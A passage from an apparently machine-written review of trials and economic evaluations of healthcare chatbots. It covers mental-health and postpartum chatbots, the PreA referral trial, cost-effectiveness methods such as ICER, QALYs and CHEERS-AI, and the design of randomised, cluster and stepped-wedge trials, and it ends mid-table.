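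Kuta and colleagues compared ChatMind with both ChatGPT and no intervention. Given the ChatGPT comparison, it seems at least as likely that any sympathetic conversation helps a little, or that people feel better when they take part in something, as that ChatMind's therapeutic method caused the improvement. With only the no-intervention group, the researchers might have credited the method. The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. Its result is also fragile, since neither chatbot produced a significant improvement on a second depression scale that the same participants completed.

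The researchers asked the no-intervention group not to use a chatbot for psychological support. This made the intervention's effect easier to isolate but the control group less realistic, because many people now turn to chatbots on their own. The usual care that a new therapy app would be compared with increasingly includes ChatGPT.

Trials are starting to compare conversational AI with human care. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which distressed university students used conversational AI, attended face-to-face group therapy or joined a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the students who used the AI had lower anxiety scores than those in group therapy. Group therapy is a harder comparison than a waiting list, but some students might prefer a chatbot to it because they dislike talking in groups, a reason that would not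 apply to individual therapy.

### A year with a chatbot for new mothers

*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports the results of a trial of Rosie, a chatbot that answers health questions from pregnant people and new parents. Norell and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open*. Rosie's developers designed it with the communities it was meant for, and the trial enrolled people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States, 47 percent of them Black. Half of the 400 participants got access to Rosie, and the other half joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month.

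After 12 months, anxiety and depression scores were nearly identical in the two groups. The adjusted difference was 0.10 points on the GAD-7 (95 percent confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and −0.23 points on the PHQ-9 (−1.05 to 0.59), where a negative number favours the chatbot, Rosie. Rosie also made no significant difference to emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, use of effective contraception or sleep.

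In the Rosie group, 98.4 percent asked at least one question, so lack of use doesn't explain this result. However, the researchers paid them 50 cents per question, up to $45, an incentive ordinary users would not have.

A better explanation is that most participants were already well. Their median PHQ-9 score at the start was 3 out of 27, so at least half could not have improved by the 3.5 points that separated the Therabot group from the waiting-list group. Rosie's trial rules out an average benefit of much more than one point in a mostly healthy group. It provides very little evidence on whether Rosie would help a mother with severe depression. The confidence interval for Rosie's effect on the share of participants with moderate to severe depression ran from a 30 percent reduction to more than a doubling.

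The book club was also a more demanding control than a waiting list, because its members received something pleasant every month and could contact the study's staff. Norell and colleagues acknowledge that this may have reduced the difference between the groups. Before paying for a chatbot, though, a health service would want to know whether a monthly book and a friendly contact do as much for new parents' mood.

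One result was unfavourable to Rosie. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, those with Rosie reported 40 percent more pregnancy-related complications (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 92 percent more). Rosie may have taught them to recognise and name problems that others overlooked, so the increase may reflect more reporting rather than more complications. The difference could also plausibly be due to chance, since the trial tested many outcomes and the difference did not appear when the researchers analysed all the time points together. All outcomes were self-reported, and medical records would have helped to establish whether the complications were real.

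Participants who used the Rosie chatbot more had GAD-7 anxiety scores 1.63 points higher than those who used it less, and they slept half an hour longer. Neither difference shows that the chatbot had an effect, since other factors could explain them. For example, anxious parents probably ask more questions.

### The dialysis pilot

Dialysis patients have to take several medicines and restrict what they eat and drink, so good answers to everyday questions might keep them out of hospital. Hwang (2026) took a first step towards testing this in a four-week study at three South Korean hospitals. One group had a GPT-4o chatbot that drew on a medical knowledge base and the patient's own clinical data, another had the same chatbot without the personal data, and a third received standard care. Of 45 patients, 42 completed the study, 14 in each group.

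The main outcome was patients' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how much they still needed to know about their medicines, diet and diagnosis, rather than a measure of their health. For both medicines and diet, patients who used the personalised chatbot ended with less need for information than those who used the general one (2.93 against 3.86). The personalised chatbot's advantage over standard care was 0.64 standard deviations for medicines and 0.54 for diet, but neither difference was statistically significant.

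How effective personalisation looks again depends on the control group. It looks very effective compared with the general chatbot, but patients who used the general chatbot seem to have ended with slightly greater needs than patients who had no chatbot. Part of the personalised version's advantage may therefore be due to the general chatbot being unhelpful. With 14 people per group, that pattern could be due to chance.

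Information needs are also an uncertain proxy for health here. A patient may know that bananas are high in potassium and eat them anyway, while a patient who has just learned about potassium may realise how much else there is to ask and report a greater need. Hwang estimates that a full trial would need 50 to 55 patients per group, but that is enough only to confirm the effect on information needs. Dialysis units already test patients' blood potassium and weigh them before each session to see how much fluid they have gained. A trial could use both measurements, at almost no extra cost, to test within a few months whether better answers change what patients eat and drink.

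## Consultation time, cost and cost-effectiveness

An AI system that leaves patients' health unchanged can still be worth buying if it delivers the same care for less money. Most claims that AI does this are based on minutes saved in the consultation. Shorter consultations save money only if the clinic puts the freed time to use, and the clinic must also pay for the software and have someone read its output. Patients may also have more tests or visits because of the AI, and whoever pays for these may not benefit from the time saved.

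### Who pays

The *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (2022) defines an economic evaluation as a comparison of the costs and consequences of alternative courses of action. The costs depend on whose budget the evaluator considers. The table shows how an extra $60 test looks from four perspectives.

| Perspective | What counts as a cost | The extra $60 test |
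| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic | Staff time, software, training | Income, if an insurer pays the clinic for each test |
| Insurer | Payments for visits, tests, drugs and hospital stays | $60, less any share the patient pays |
| Patient | Fees, travel, lost earnings, time | The patient's share, plus the time the test takes |
| Society | All the resources used, whoever pays for them | The staff, equipment and patient time that go into the test |

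From society's perspective, the only costs are the resources used. The insurer's payment to the clinic does not count, because it only transfers money from one to the other. A tool can therefore save a clinic money without reducing costs to society, for example by having patients do work that staff used to do. The triple aim's cost per person is closest to the insurer's perspective.

### Cost per unit of health

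If a system costs more than usual care but also improves health, the evaluator needs to know how much each unit of health costs. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost divided by the extra health gained:

ICER = (cost with AI − cost of usual care) / (health with AI − health with usual care)

The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length and quality of life. Researchers usually score quality with a questionnaire about things such as pain, mobility and mood, on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year at 0.7 counts as 0.7.

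Suppose a chatbot for people with depression raises their quality of life from 0.70 to 0.72 for six months and costs £150 more per patient than usual care. The health gain is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01 QALYs, so the ICER is £15,000 per QALY.

Whether that is good value depends on what the payer is willing to spend. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on this. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that NICE used to regard a medicine as cost-effective below £20,000 per QALY, weighed other factors between £20,000 and £30,000, and regarded anything higher as poor value. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000–£35,000. According to NICE, the new range applies only to products in its technology appraisals, and the government has not yet decided whether to extend it to the rest of NICE's guidance, including its guidance on digital tools.

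Net monetary benefit uses the same figures but converts the health gain into money:

Net monetary benefit = (value of a QALY × extra QALYs) − extra cost

At £20,000 per QALY, the depression chatbot's health gain is worth £200 per patient and its cost is £150. The net benefit is £50 per patient, and because this is positive, the chatbot is worth its cost at that threshold.

Net benefit is often safer to use for AI systems, because many of them might save money and the ICER is confusing when the extra cost is negative. A system that saves £100 and gains 0.01 QALYs has an ICER of −£10,000 per QALY, and so does one that costs £100 more and loses 0.01 QALYs. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, their net benefits are £300 and −£300, so only the first is worth buying.

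### The PreA trial

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether a patient-facing chatbot saves doctors' time. The trial tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where patients often go straight to a specialist without anyone having taken a history or written a referral letter. PreA, which runs on the small model GPT-4o mini, takes a history by voice or text, suggests one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, proposes tests and writes a referral report for the specialist.

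Between February and April 2025, staff approached patients in the waiting rooms of 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from a medical assistant, or to see the specialist as usual, and analysed data from 2,069 of them, about 690 in each arm. The specialist read PreA's report on the patient's phone and so could not copy it into the notes. For control patients, the specialist received a report giving only age and sex.

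| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 minutes | None |
| Care coordination, rated by specialists from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients from 1 to 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Satisfaction, rated by patients from 1 to 5 | 3.99 | 3.41 |

Consultations were 28.7 percent shorter with PreA (95 percent confidence interval 22.7 to 34.8). Specialists spent an average of 0.25 minutes reading a PreA report and 0.07 minutes reading the control report. After subtracting the extra reading time, the net saving was about 1.09 minutes per patient. Consultations were about as short when an assistant helped the patient (3.17 minutes), so a hospital would not need to pay for an assistant.

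Tao and colleagues also looked at whether specialists used the time saved to see more patients. Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. The time saved could plausibly explain this difference. At most two thirds of a participating specialist's patients used PreA, or about 19 per shift. Saving 1.09 minutes on each would free about 21 minutes, enough for almost five more consultations of the usual length. But the trial did not randomise the specialists, and those who agreed to take part may already have been faster.

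The researchers report that waiting times were similar, at 33.5 minutes for patients of participating specialists and 34.7 for patients of the others, even though participating specialists saw more patients. But they compared waiting times between specialists matched on patients seen per shift, which removes the difference in workload that might have lengthened the wait. The comparison therefore can't show that participating specialists saw more patients without longer waits.

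### Criticisms of the trial

Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, calls the trial one of the more rigorous of its kind, but argues that two of its three main outcomes depend on people who knew which arm they were rating. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists could tell a full report from one that gave only age and sex. Tao and colleagues had acknowledged the risk of bias in patients' ratings, but argued that the objective and subjective results were consistent, that doctors' notes did not differ between the arms, and that consultations in the control arm were about as long as usual for such hospitals. Basu finds these arguments reasonable but not sufficient, because the novelty of the tool and the extra attention could still have raised the ratings.

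The care coordination score is also a problem because it consists of one rating of how much the report helped, and almost any structured report would beat a line with the patient's age and sex. Basu accepts that this bare report represents usual care in these hospitals. But the result then shows only that a report is better than no report, and a paper form that patients fill in while they wait might achieve some of the same gain at almost no cost. Basu also objects to describing the increase as 113.1 percent, because the percentage depends on an arbitrary scale. It is less misleading to describe the increase as about two points out of five.

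The consultation times come from the PreA platform and hospital records, so they are the most reliable of the main results. They could still be biased, because the specialist decides when to end the visit and knows that the patient has already answered the routine questions. A shorter visit is also not necessarily better, since these consultations were already very short. Basu cites a review of 67 countries in which average consultation times ranged from under 1 minute to more than 22 minutes.

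Basu's objection about effort applies most directly to cost. Patients spent 3.51 minutes with PreA to save the specialist 1.27 minutes of consultation, so part of the saving is work that patients took over. Tao and colleagues kept the interview to eight to ten exchanges to limit this burden, but did not estimate the cost of patients' time. That cost may be small, since patients used PreA in the waiting room, where they would otherwise have spent about half an hour with little to do. It would be higher if the hospital asked them to complete the interview at home. It would also be higher for people who struggle with reading or phones, which is why Basu wants equity measured as an outcome.

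The most important gap is that the trial measured no health outcome. It did not check diagnoses against a reference standard or count adverse events, repeat visits or later use of care. To test whether PreA had changed doctors' decisions, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the notes of PreA patients from those of the control arm. The classifier did little better than chance, and they concluded that doctors were not simply adopting PreA's suggestions. Basu considers this weaker evidence than recording which suggestions doctors accepted, changed or rejected. Many of the notes were also incomplete, so in a large share of cases PreA's diagnosis could not be compared with the doctor's.

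Tao and colleagues call for larger trials with longer follow-up and a cost-effectiveness analysis. Another trial in China, *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026), may help show whether AI reports distort physicians' decisions. According to its January 2026 registration, it will test for this and also measure consultation length and the number of patients seen.

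### A second chatbot, without usual care

PreA's developers refined it with the help of patients, carers and health workers, a method called co-design. An overlapping team used a similar method for P&P Care, a primary-care chatbot for communities with few doctors that also runs on GPT-4o mini. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of P&P Care with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone used the chatbot, and half also had access to short lessons beforehand, such as videos of up to 30 seconds on how to start and end the conversation.

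Blinded raters scored the main outcome, awareness of one's own health needs, from the transcripts. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. Participants' own ratings hardly differed (3.79 with the lessons and 3.72 without). The lessons may therefore have taught people more about talking to a chatbot than about their health, since a person who describes symptoms fully will seem more aware in a transcript. Rural residents, who have the fewest doctors, gained 0.53 points, while urban residents gained 0.73.

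This trial can show that the lessons are worth adding to the chatbot, but it can't show that the chatbot is worth adding to primary care, because it had no usual-care group. Li and colleagues wanted one, but doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded. They instead compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recordings from clinics, and raters gave the chatbot higher scores for diagnosis (4.13 with the lessons, against 2.86 for usual care). But the clinicians examined the patient in 39.1 percent of the recorded consultations, and a transcript includes little of what they learned from the examination.

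An economic evaluation most needs the missing comparison between the chatbot and the care patients would have without it. In a village without a doctor, the chatbot adds to the health budget but provides care that people would not otherwise get. In a city, it might replace some clinic visits and save money. The trial provides no figures for either case.

### From minutes to dollars

A calculation with invented prices shows how easily other costs can offset a saving in time. Suppose a health system pays $2 a minute for specialists and also pays for tests. Each consultation is 1.27 minutes shorter, as in the PreA trial, but the specialist spends half a minute reading the AI's report, and the software costs $0.40 per patient.

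| Item | Amount per patient |
| --- | --- |
| Consultation time saved (1.27 × $2) | +$2.54 |
| Time to read the report (0.5 × $2) | −$1.00 |
| Software | −$0.40 |
| **Gain before any extra tests** | **+$1.14** |
| One extra $60 test for every 40 patients | −$1.50 |
| **Result** | **−$0.36** |

One extra $60 test per 53 patients is enough to cancel the gain of $1.14 per patient. The result is just as sensitive to reading time. In the PreA trial, specialists spent only 0.18 minutes longer on the AI's report than on the control report. Using that figure, which is about 20 seconds lower than the one assumed above, raises the gain before extra tests to $1.78 and turns the loss of $0.36 into a gain of $0.28.

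An increase of one test for every 40 patients, or 2.5 percentage points, would be hard to detect in a trial. Tao and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of tests ordered, but they compared only about 300 patients' notes per arm. If about a fifth of patients normally get a test, chance alone could shift the difference between two groups of that size by nearly seven percentage points in either direction.

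The result also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. An insurer that pays a fixed fee per consultation gains nothing from a shorter visit, so it would count only the $1.50. A clinic that earns a fee for each test would count both the time saved and the extra income. The clinic could therefore want to adopt a tool that raises the insurer's costs.

Even the $2.54 is a saving only if the specialist does something useful with the time saved. If the specialist sees another patient, the hospital gets more care for the same salary, although its total spending doesn't fall. The hospital saves nothing if the specialist finishes early or waits for the next patient. Clinicians who used AI scribes, for instance, may have spent some of the time they saved on other tasks.

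The tool could still be good value despite the loss of $0.36 per patient. At an assumed $50,000 per QALY, a gain of 0.0000072 QALYs per patient, or about four minutes of life in full health, would offset the loss. The tool would easily be worth the money if even a few of the extra tests found a treatable disease early. If the tests mostly led to false alarms, the cost would be higher than the table suggests.

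### Easier access and demand for care

Seeing a doctor usually means booking, travelling and waiting. AI can remove some of this effort, and people may then seek help for problems they would have ignored. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each person makes three visits a year at $50 each, or $150 in total. If AI cuts the cost of a visit by 10 percent, to $45, but people make 3.5 visits, the payer's spending per person rises by 5 percent, to $157.50.

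A chatbot could also reduce demand by answering questions that would otherwise have led to a visit. Surveys suggest that chatbots lead some people to seek care and others to forgo it. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026) describes a survey by the insurance marketplace eHealth in which 37 percent of people who used AI for health said its advice had led them not to get care, and 30 percent said it had led them to get care. Pharmacy Business reports a British survey from March 2026 in which 15 percent of people had consulted a chatbot instead of arranging a GP appointment. In a US survey by Gallup in late 2025, 59 percent of people who had recently used AI for health had used it for research before a visit, and 56 percent had done so after one.

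These surveys can't establish the effect on spending. People may not know what they would have done without the chatbot, and avoiding a visit today doesn't save money if the patient goes to hospital next month with a worse illness.

The best-measured effects come from *Directional AI Advice*, the Chinese experiment with a pre-visit chatbot. Offering patients the chatbot raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from about 23 percent. For the minority who used it, the researchers estimate a rise of about 16 points.

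The conversation logs suggest a reason for the extra tests. Patients mentioned tests in only 8.5 percent of their messages, but the chatbot brought them up in 58.2 percent of its replies. When it mentioned a test, it recommended it without any warning 94.5 percent of the time, whereas it usually attached warnings to medicines. The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a developer can be blamed for a harmful drug but does not pay for an unnecessary test. Six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended tests just as freely when given the same opening messages. The extra tests occurred mainly with doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere. A panel of raters also judged AMIE's plans less cost-effective than doctors' plans, which may reflect the same tendency.

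Total spending nevertheless did not change significantly. Among patients with access to the chatbot, spending per visit was about 6.3 yuan higher on tests, but 1.8 yuan lower on traditional Chinese medicines and 5.0 yuan lower on other drugs, a net decrease of about 0.5 yuan. Each of these estimates is imprecise, so a modest rise or fall in total spending is possible. The net effect could also differ elsewhere. Doctors at this hospital prescribed so often that there was a lot of room to cut drug spending, and a clinic that already prescribes sparingly might spend more on tests without saving on drugs.

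The effects may also change with time. In the months after the experiment, the same patients still had a 1.6-point increase in testing, but the reduction in prescriptions had faded. If that pattern is real, costs could rise later, though the researchers consider the evidence only suggestive.

Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing a fall in demand, but the estimate is only marginally significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for similarities among patients of the same doctor. Some patients may also have gone to a different hospital instead.

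More fundamentally, everyone had already booked an appointment, so the experiment could not show whether a chatbot makes people book more appointments or fewer. Testing that requires researchers to offer the chatbot to people before they decide to seek care, then count all their visits. The trial of Rosie came close to this design and found no significant difference in emergency visits.

Higher demand can be a good outcome. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) assesses two chatbots, Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, that let people refer themselves to the NHS's talking therapies for anxiety and depression at any hour. One study found that Limbic Access increased referrals from groups that mental health services often miss, including ethnic minorities and people with diverse gender identities. These referrals add to the NHS's costs,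 but the service treats only about 13 percent of the people in the community who have anxiety or depression, and the NHS wants to treat more. Counting the extra referrals only as a cost would therefore penalise the chatbot for helping the service meet its aim.

### Economic evaluations so far

Full economic evaluations of conversational systems are very rare. According to the *Committee discussion*, NICE's reviewers found no published economic evidence on Limbic Access or Wysa that met their criteria. They therefore calculated how much benefit the chatbots would need to provide to justify their price.

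NICE's *Information about the technologies* lists a low licence fee for Limbic Access, between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral depending on volume. If the chatbots saved no time, each referral would have to produce a gain of 0.0003 QALYs to be cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY. That gain is worth £6, roughly the licence fee, and equals less than three hours in full health.

The chatbots could easily provide that much benefit, for instance by getting some people into treatment a little sooner, but the low requirement is not evidence that they do. A trial could not confirm such a small gain directly. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.2 in QALYs between patients, it would need about 7 million patients per arm to detect a difference of 0.0003. For cheap software, evaluators therefore have to measure outcomes such as time to treatment and recovery, and model the QALYs from those.

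The reported time savings are 12.7 minutes per assessment for Limbic Access and 16 to 21 minutes for Wysa. The figure for Wysa comes from the company, and NICE considered the net saving uncertain for both. Clinicians told the NICE committee that they would use the time for better conversations rather than shorten appointments. In that case, the NHS would save no money on staff, and the benefit would have to be better health for patients. The calculation also left out the costs of training, promotion and the safety checks that the NHS requires for digital products, and the clinicians said those checks can be expensive.

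Dora, an automated system that phones patients after cataract surgery, asks about symptoms such as pain, redness and flashing lights, then recommends whether a clinician needs to follow up. Newcastle University (2024) reported an estimated saving of about £35 per patient compared with standard care. According to *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, this is a saving in staff costs. A full economic evaluation would also include the effect on patients' eyes.

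Missed complications could offset the saving. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* cites a study in which Dora identified 94 percent of patients who needed further care and correctly cleared 86 percent of those who did not. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients need further care. Dora would then miss 6 of them and refer 126 others unnecessarily. The staff saving for 1,000 patients is £35,000, which at £20,000 per QALY is worth 1.75 QALYs. If the six missed patients lost an average of 0.29 QALYs more than under standard care, the net benefit would be zero. Losing sight in one eye after a late diagnosis could cause a loss that large, but most of the six would probably have a minor problem, or call the clinic when it got worse. Dora is likely to be good value under these assumptions, though an evaluator should follow up the missed patients to confirm this.

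The saving also depends on how many patients Dora can clear and on what it replaces. In a Dutch study of a version of Dora, the system correctly identified 41.4 percent of patients as having no clinical concerns one week after surgery, so a clinician might still have to call about six in ten. According to the paper, the system's cost-effectiveness in the Netherlands still needed research, and some clinics don't schedule an early follow-up visit after an uncomplicated operation. In those clinics, an automated call adds to the cost because it doesn't replace a visit.

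None of this shows what a language model would save in the same role. The version of Dora the NHS uses follows fixed rules, according to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*. A clinical trial is due to test a version that uses a language model to talk to patients in several languages but keeps the fixed rules for deciding who needs follow-up. The new version may clear more patients because it can ask what they mean, or it may take longer to check because its conversations are less predictable.

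### The CHEERS-AI reporting standard

Readers can judge a claimed saving only if the evaluator reports how it came about. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for this, called CHEERS-AI. Of its 38 items, 28 come from the general CHEERS checklist, eight of those with added guidance on AI, and ten are new (Sagoo and Richardson, *Reporting standards for economic evaluations of artificial intelligence interventions*, 2024). Evaluators have to state what the AI does in the patient's care, how its developers built and validated it, how they measured its effect, whether the AI learns over time, and what a clinic needs to use it.

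The item on learning over time is especially relevant to AI dialogue, because a developer can change the model after the evaluation. An update may lower the cost, improve the model's questions or lead to more recommended tests, and any of these would change the result. An evaluator should name the version tested and recalculate the net benefit under different assumptions about price and accuracy.

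Few evaluators seem to have used CHEERS-AI yet. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reviews 18 economic evaluations of AI that checks photographs for eye disease. Seven reported using the general CHEERS checklist and none mentioned CHEERS-AI, although most were published before CHEERS-AI existed. The checklist also covers only what evaluators report, not which costs they include. An evaluator could complete every item, take the clinic's perspective and leave out patients' time and the tests that insurers pay for, as long as they disclosed these choices.

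## Randomised trials and their alternatives

A cost saving, a drop in complaints or a better rating is evidence for an AI system only if it would not have happened without the system. The most reliable way to establish this is to assign the AI at random. People who choose to use a chatbot differ from those who don't, as the Chinese survey of pre-visit chatbots showed, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in unrecorded ways, and the confidence interval allows for the differences that remain by chance.

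Thirunavukarasu adds that nobody can predict all the ways an AI system might affect patients. A chatbot could give accurate advice and still do harm by putting another obstacle between patients and a human clinician. A trial measures the net effect of all these influences.

### Why AI dialogue is hard to randomise

If the same clinician saw some patients with an AI system and others without it, what they learned from the AI would carry over to the patients seen without it and shrink the difference between the groups. This carryover is a form of contamination, so Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers rather than patients in the Penda trial. Officers in both arms still shared clinics and could exchange ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control arm access to the AI. The error accounted for 45 protocol violations, too few to matter much.

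Researchers can also test for this kind of contamination, as *Directional AI Advice* did with two layers of randomisation. The first assigned 117 doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. The second offered the chatbot to a random half of the exposed doctors' patients. If exposed doctors had changed their habits, their patients without the chatbot would have received different care from the unexposed doctors' patients. The researchers found no significant difference. But only about one in twelve of the exposed doctors' patients in the experiment had used the chatbot, and the doctors never got its advice directly, so the result is weak evidence about a tool like Penda's, which comments on every consultation.

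Blinding is also difficult. At Penda, the clinical officers knew whether they had the AI, although patients and assessors did not. If the AI talks to patients, they also know which arm they are in, unless the control group gets a chatbot too. The visit-preparation trial gave both groups a chatbot, so it could not compare the AI with usual care. A dummy version of a tool that advises clinicians would have to give them useless advice, which would be hard to justify ethically. Evaluators can partly compensate by taking outcomes from records and using assessors who don't know which arm a patient was in.

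Patients in the control group can also use a public chatbot. Tan and colleagues cite a poll in which one in four US adults used AI for health advice. Clinicians can use one too, and *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* lists help with possible diagnoses among the potential uses of general-purpose chatbots. If a quarter of the control group use something as good as the system under test, the difference between the arms falls by a quarter, and the trial needs 1/0.75², or about 1.78, times as many patients to detect it.

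One solution is to run the trial where few people use such tools. The hospital in *Directional AI Advice* serves a mostly rural part of Sichuan, where 44 percent of the patients were farmers and few were likely to know generative AI. *Impact of an interdisciplinary digital consultation platform on general practitioner referrals*, a Dutch trial of a platform on which GPs consult specialists, was also run in a region where hardly any GPs already used the platform. This gives a clearer estimate of the tool's effect compared with using no such tool. But a clinic whose patients already use ChatGPT needs to know what the tool adds beyond ChatGPT, so its control group should be free to use public chatbots, and the evaluator should ask how many did.

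Finally, people who consent to a trial may be unlike those who don't. During the AMIE study in Boston, the clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits, but Brodeur and colleagues analysed only 98 patients. Recruitment was so slow that the team raised the payment for a conversation from $25 to $50 partway through. Almost a quarter of participants had already used a chatbot for their own health. About half of the participants were under 50, whereas over half of all the visits were by people over 60, so the results may not apply to the clinic's older patients.

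At Penda, by contrast, only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined, perhaps because the trial asked little of them beyond answering a few questions. In the Wisconsin trial of AI scribes, only 22 patients refused, 0.08 percent of the total, according to Afshar and Baumann. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the hospital had already bought the software for clinical use and asked patients for consent during routine care. The trial instead selected among clinicians, who had to be willing to use the software, own an Apple device and see at least 20 patients a week.

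### Individual randomisation

In the simplest design, a computer randomly assigns each eligible person to the AI or to usual care, and the researchers follow both groups for the same length of time. This works well for chatbots that talk to patients, such as PreA, because one patient's conversation rarely affects another's care.

Clinicians can be randomised individually when the outcome is their own workload or burnout. With few participants, however, chance can put most of the exhausted clinicians in one arm. The UCLA scribe trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, reduced this risk by allowing only assignments in which the arms were similar in time spent on notes, burnout and clinic days per week.

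### Cluster randomisation and the design effect

Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as all patients of one clinician. It limits contamination, but it requires more patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information than a patient of a different clinician would. The intracluster correlation coefficient, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if patients of the same clinician are no more alike than any others, and 1 if their outcomes are identical. With m patients per clinician, the trial needs more patients than an individually randomised one by this factor:

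design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The Penda trial's analysis included 9,347 patients seen by 103 clinicians, or about 91 patients per clinician. If the intracluster correlation (ρ) were 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, and the 9,347 patients would provide as much information as about 4,900 independent ones.

The value of 0.01 is illustrative but typical of primary care. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median of 0.01 across 17 trials. It cites an analysis of 1,039 coefficients with the same average, half of them between 0 and 0.03, and another analysis with a median of 0.045. Most of these coefficients measure how alike patients of the same practice are, and patients of the same clinician could be more alike. The table shows how much the value matters for a trial of Penda's size.

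| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 9,347 |
| 0.0056 (implied by the trial's own plan) | 1.5 | 6,200 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 4,900 |
| 0.03 | 3.7 | 2,500 |
| 0.045 | 5.05 | 1,900 |

The formula also shows that adding clinicians helps more than adding patients per clinician. One clinician's m patients count as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent patients, which can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.01, 91 patients count as 48 independent ones, 182 count as 65, and the limit is 100. Reliably detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0 to 1.5 percent takes about 10,800 independent patients per arm, and therefore at least 108 clinicians per arm at this ρ. Penda had about half that many, so if ρ was 0.01, running the trial for longer with the same clinicians would not have made it large enough.

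An evaluator might therefore prefer to randomise patients rather than clinicians and accept some contamination. If contamination removes a share c of the difference between the arms, the trial needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients. This factor reaches 1.9 when c is about 27 percent, so with less contamination than that, randomising patients would need a smaller trial than randomising clinicians with a design effect of 1.9. But contamination also makes the estimated benefit too small, which clustering doesn't do, and missing a quarter of the effect could lead a clinic to reject a useful tool.

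### Stepped-wedge trials

In a stepped-wedge trial, such as the Wisconsin trial of AI scribes, everyone eventually gets the AI, at a randomly assigned time. This is a simplified timetable for three groups.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Usual care | AI | AI | AI |
| B | Usual care | Usual care | AI | AI |
| C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | AI |

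The steps can be much finer. In a trial outside AI, *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, ten hospitals spent 24 weeks in the control condition, then switched to the intervention, one every two weeks.

Hospitals like the stepped-wedge design because they can rarely train everyone at once, which is why the Wisconsin team chose it. Participants may also be more willing to join if they know they will get the tool. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* gives the second reason for a planned stepped-wedge trial in Brazil that will randomise whole cities.

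The AI periods come later than the usual-care periods, so changes over time can look like effects of the AI. Suppose burnout falls by 0.1 points per period for everyone, perhaps because winter is ending, and the AI has no effect. In the timetable above, the average AI period is 1.67 periods later than the average usual-care period, so the AI would appear to reduce burnout by 0.17 points. Analysts therefore adjust for the period, as Afshar and Baumann did. But everyone has the AI in period 4, so the trial has no simultaneous comparison for the longest-running effects. If the vendor updates the software in period 3, the groups also use different versions for different lengths of time.

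### Losses after randomisation

When patients decline to join a trial, the result may apply to fewer people, but the comparison between the arms is still fair. Excluding people after randomisation can make the comparison unfair, because the treatment may influence who remains.

The visit-preparation trial randomised 5,960 people and analysed 802. Only 1,656 people started using their chatbot, which accounts for most of the loss. This probably did little to bias the comparison, because the chatbots had the same interface and people who never started could not tell them apart. The share who started was also similar in both groups, at 27 to 28 percent if the 1:2:2 allocation worked as planned.

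The later exclusions are more concerning. The researchers removed conversations that were empty or not about health, that began outside the intended part of the app, or that came from ineligible people. They kept 141 of 378 control conversations (37 percent) and 725 of 1,579 conversations with the visit-preparation chatbot (46 percent). A chatbot that opens with good questions may turn an idle "hello" into a conversation about health, which is then included in the analysis.

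In an invented example of this effect, each group has 100 users, 40 keen and 60 casual. The two chatbots are equally good, each satisfying 80 percent of keen users and 40 percent of casual users. The only difference is that the new chatbot draws more casual users into a conversation that qualifies for the analysis.

| | Control chatbot | New chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
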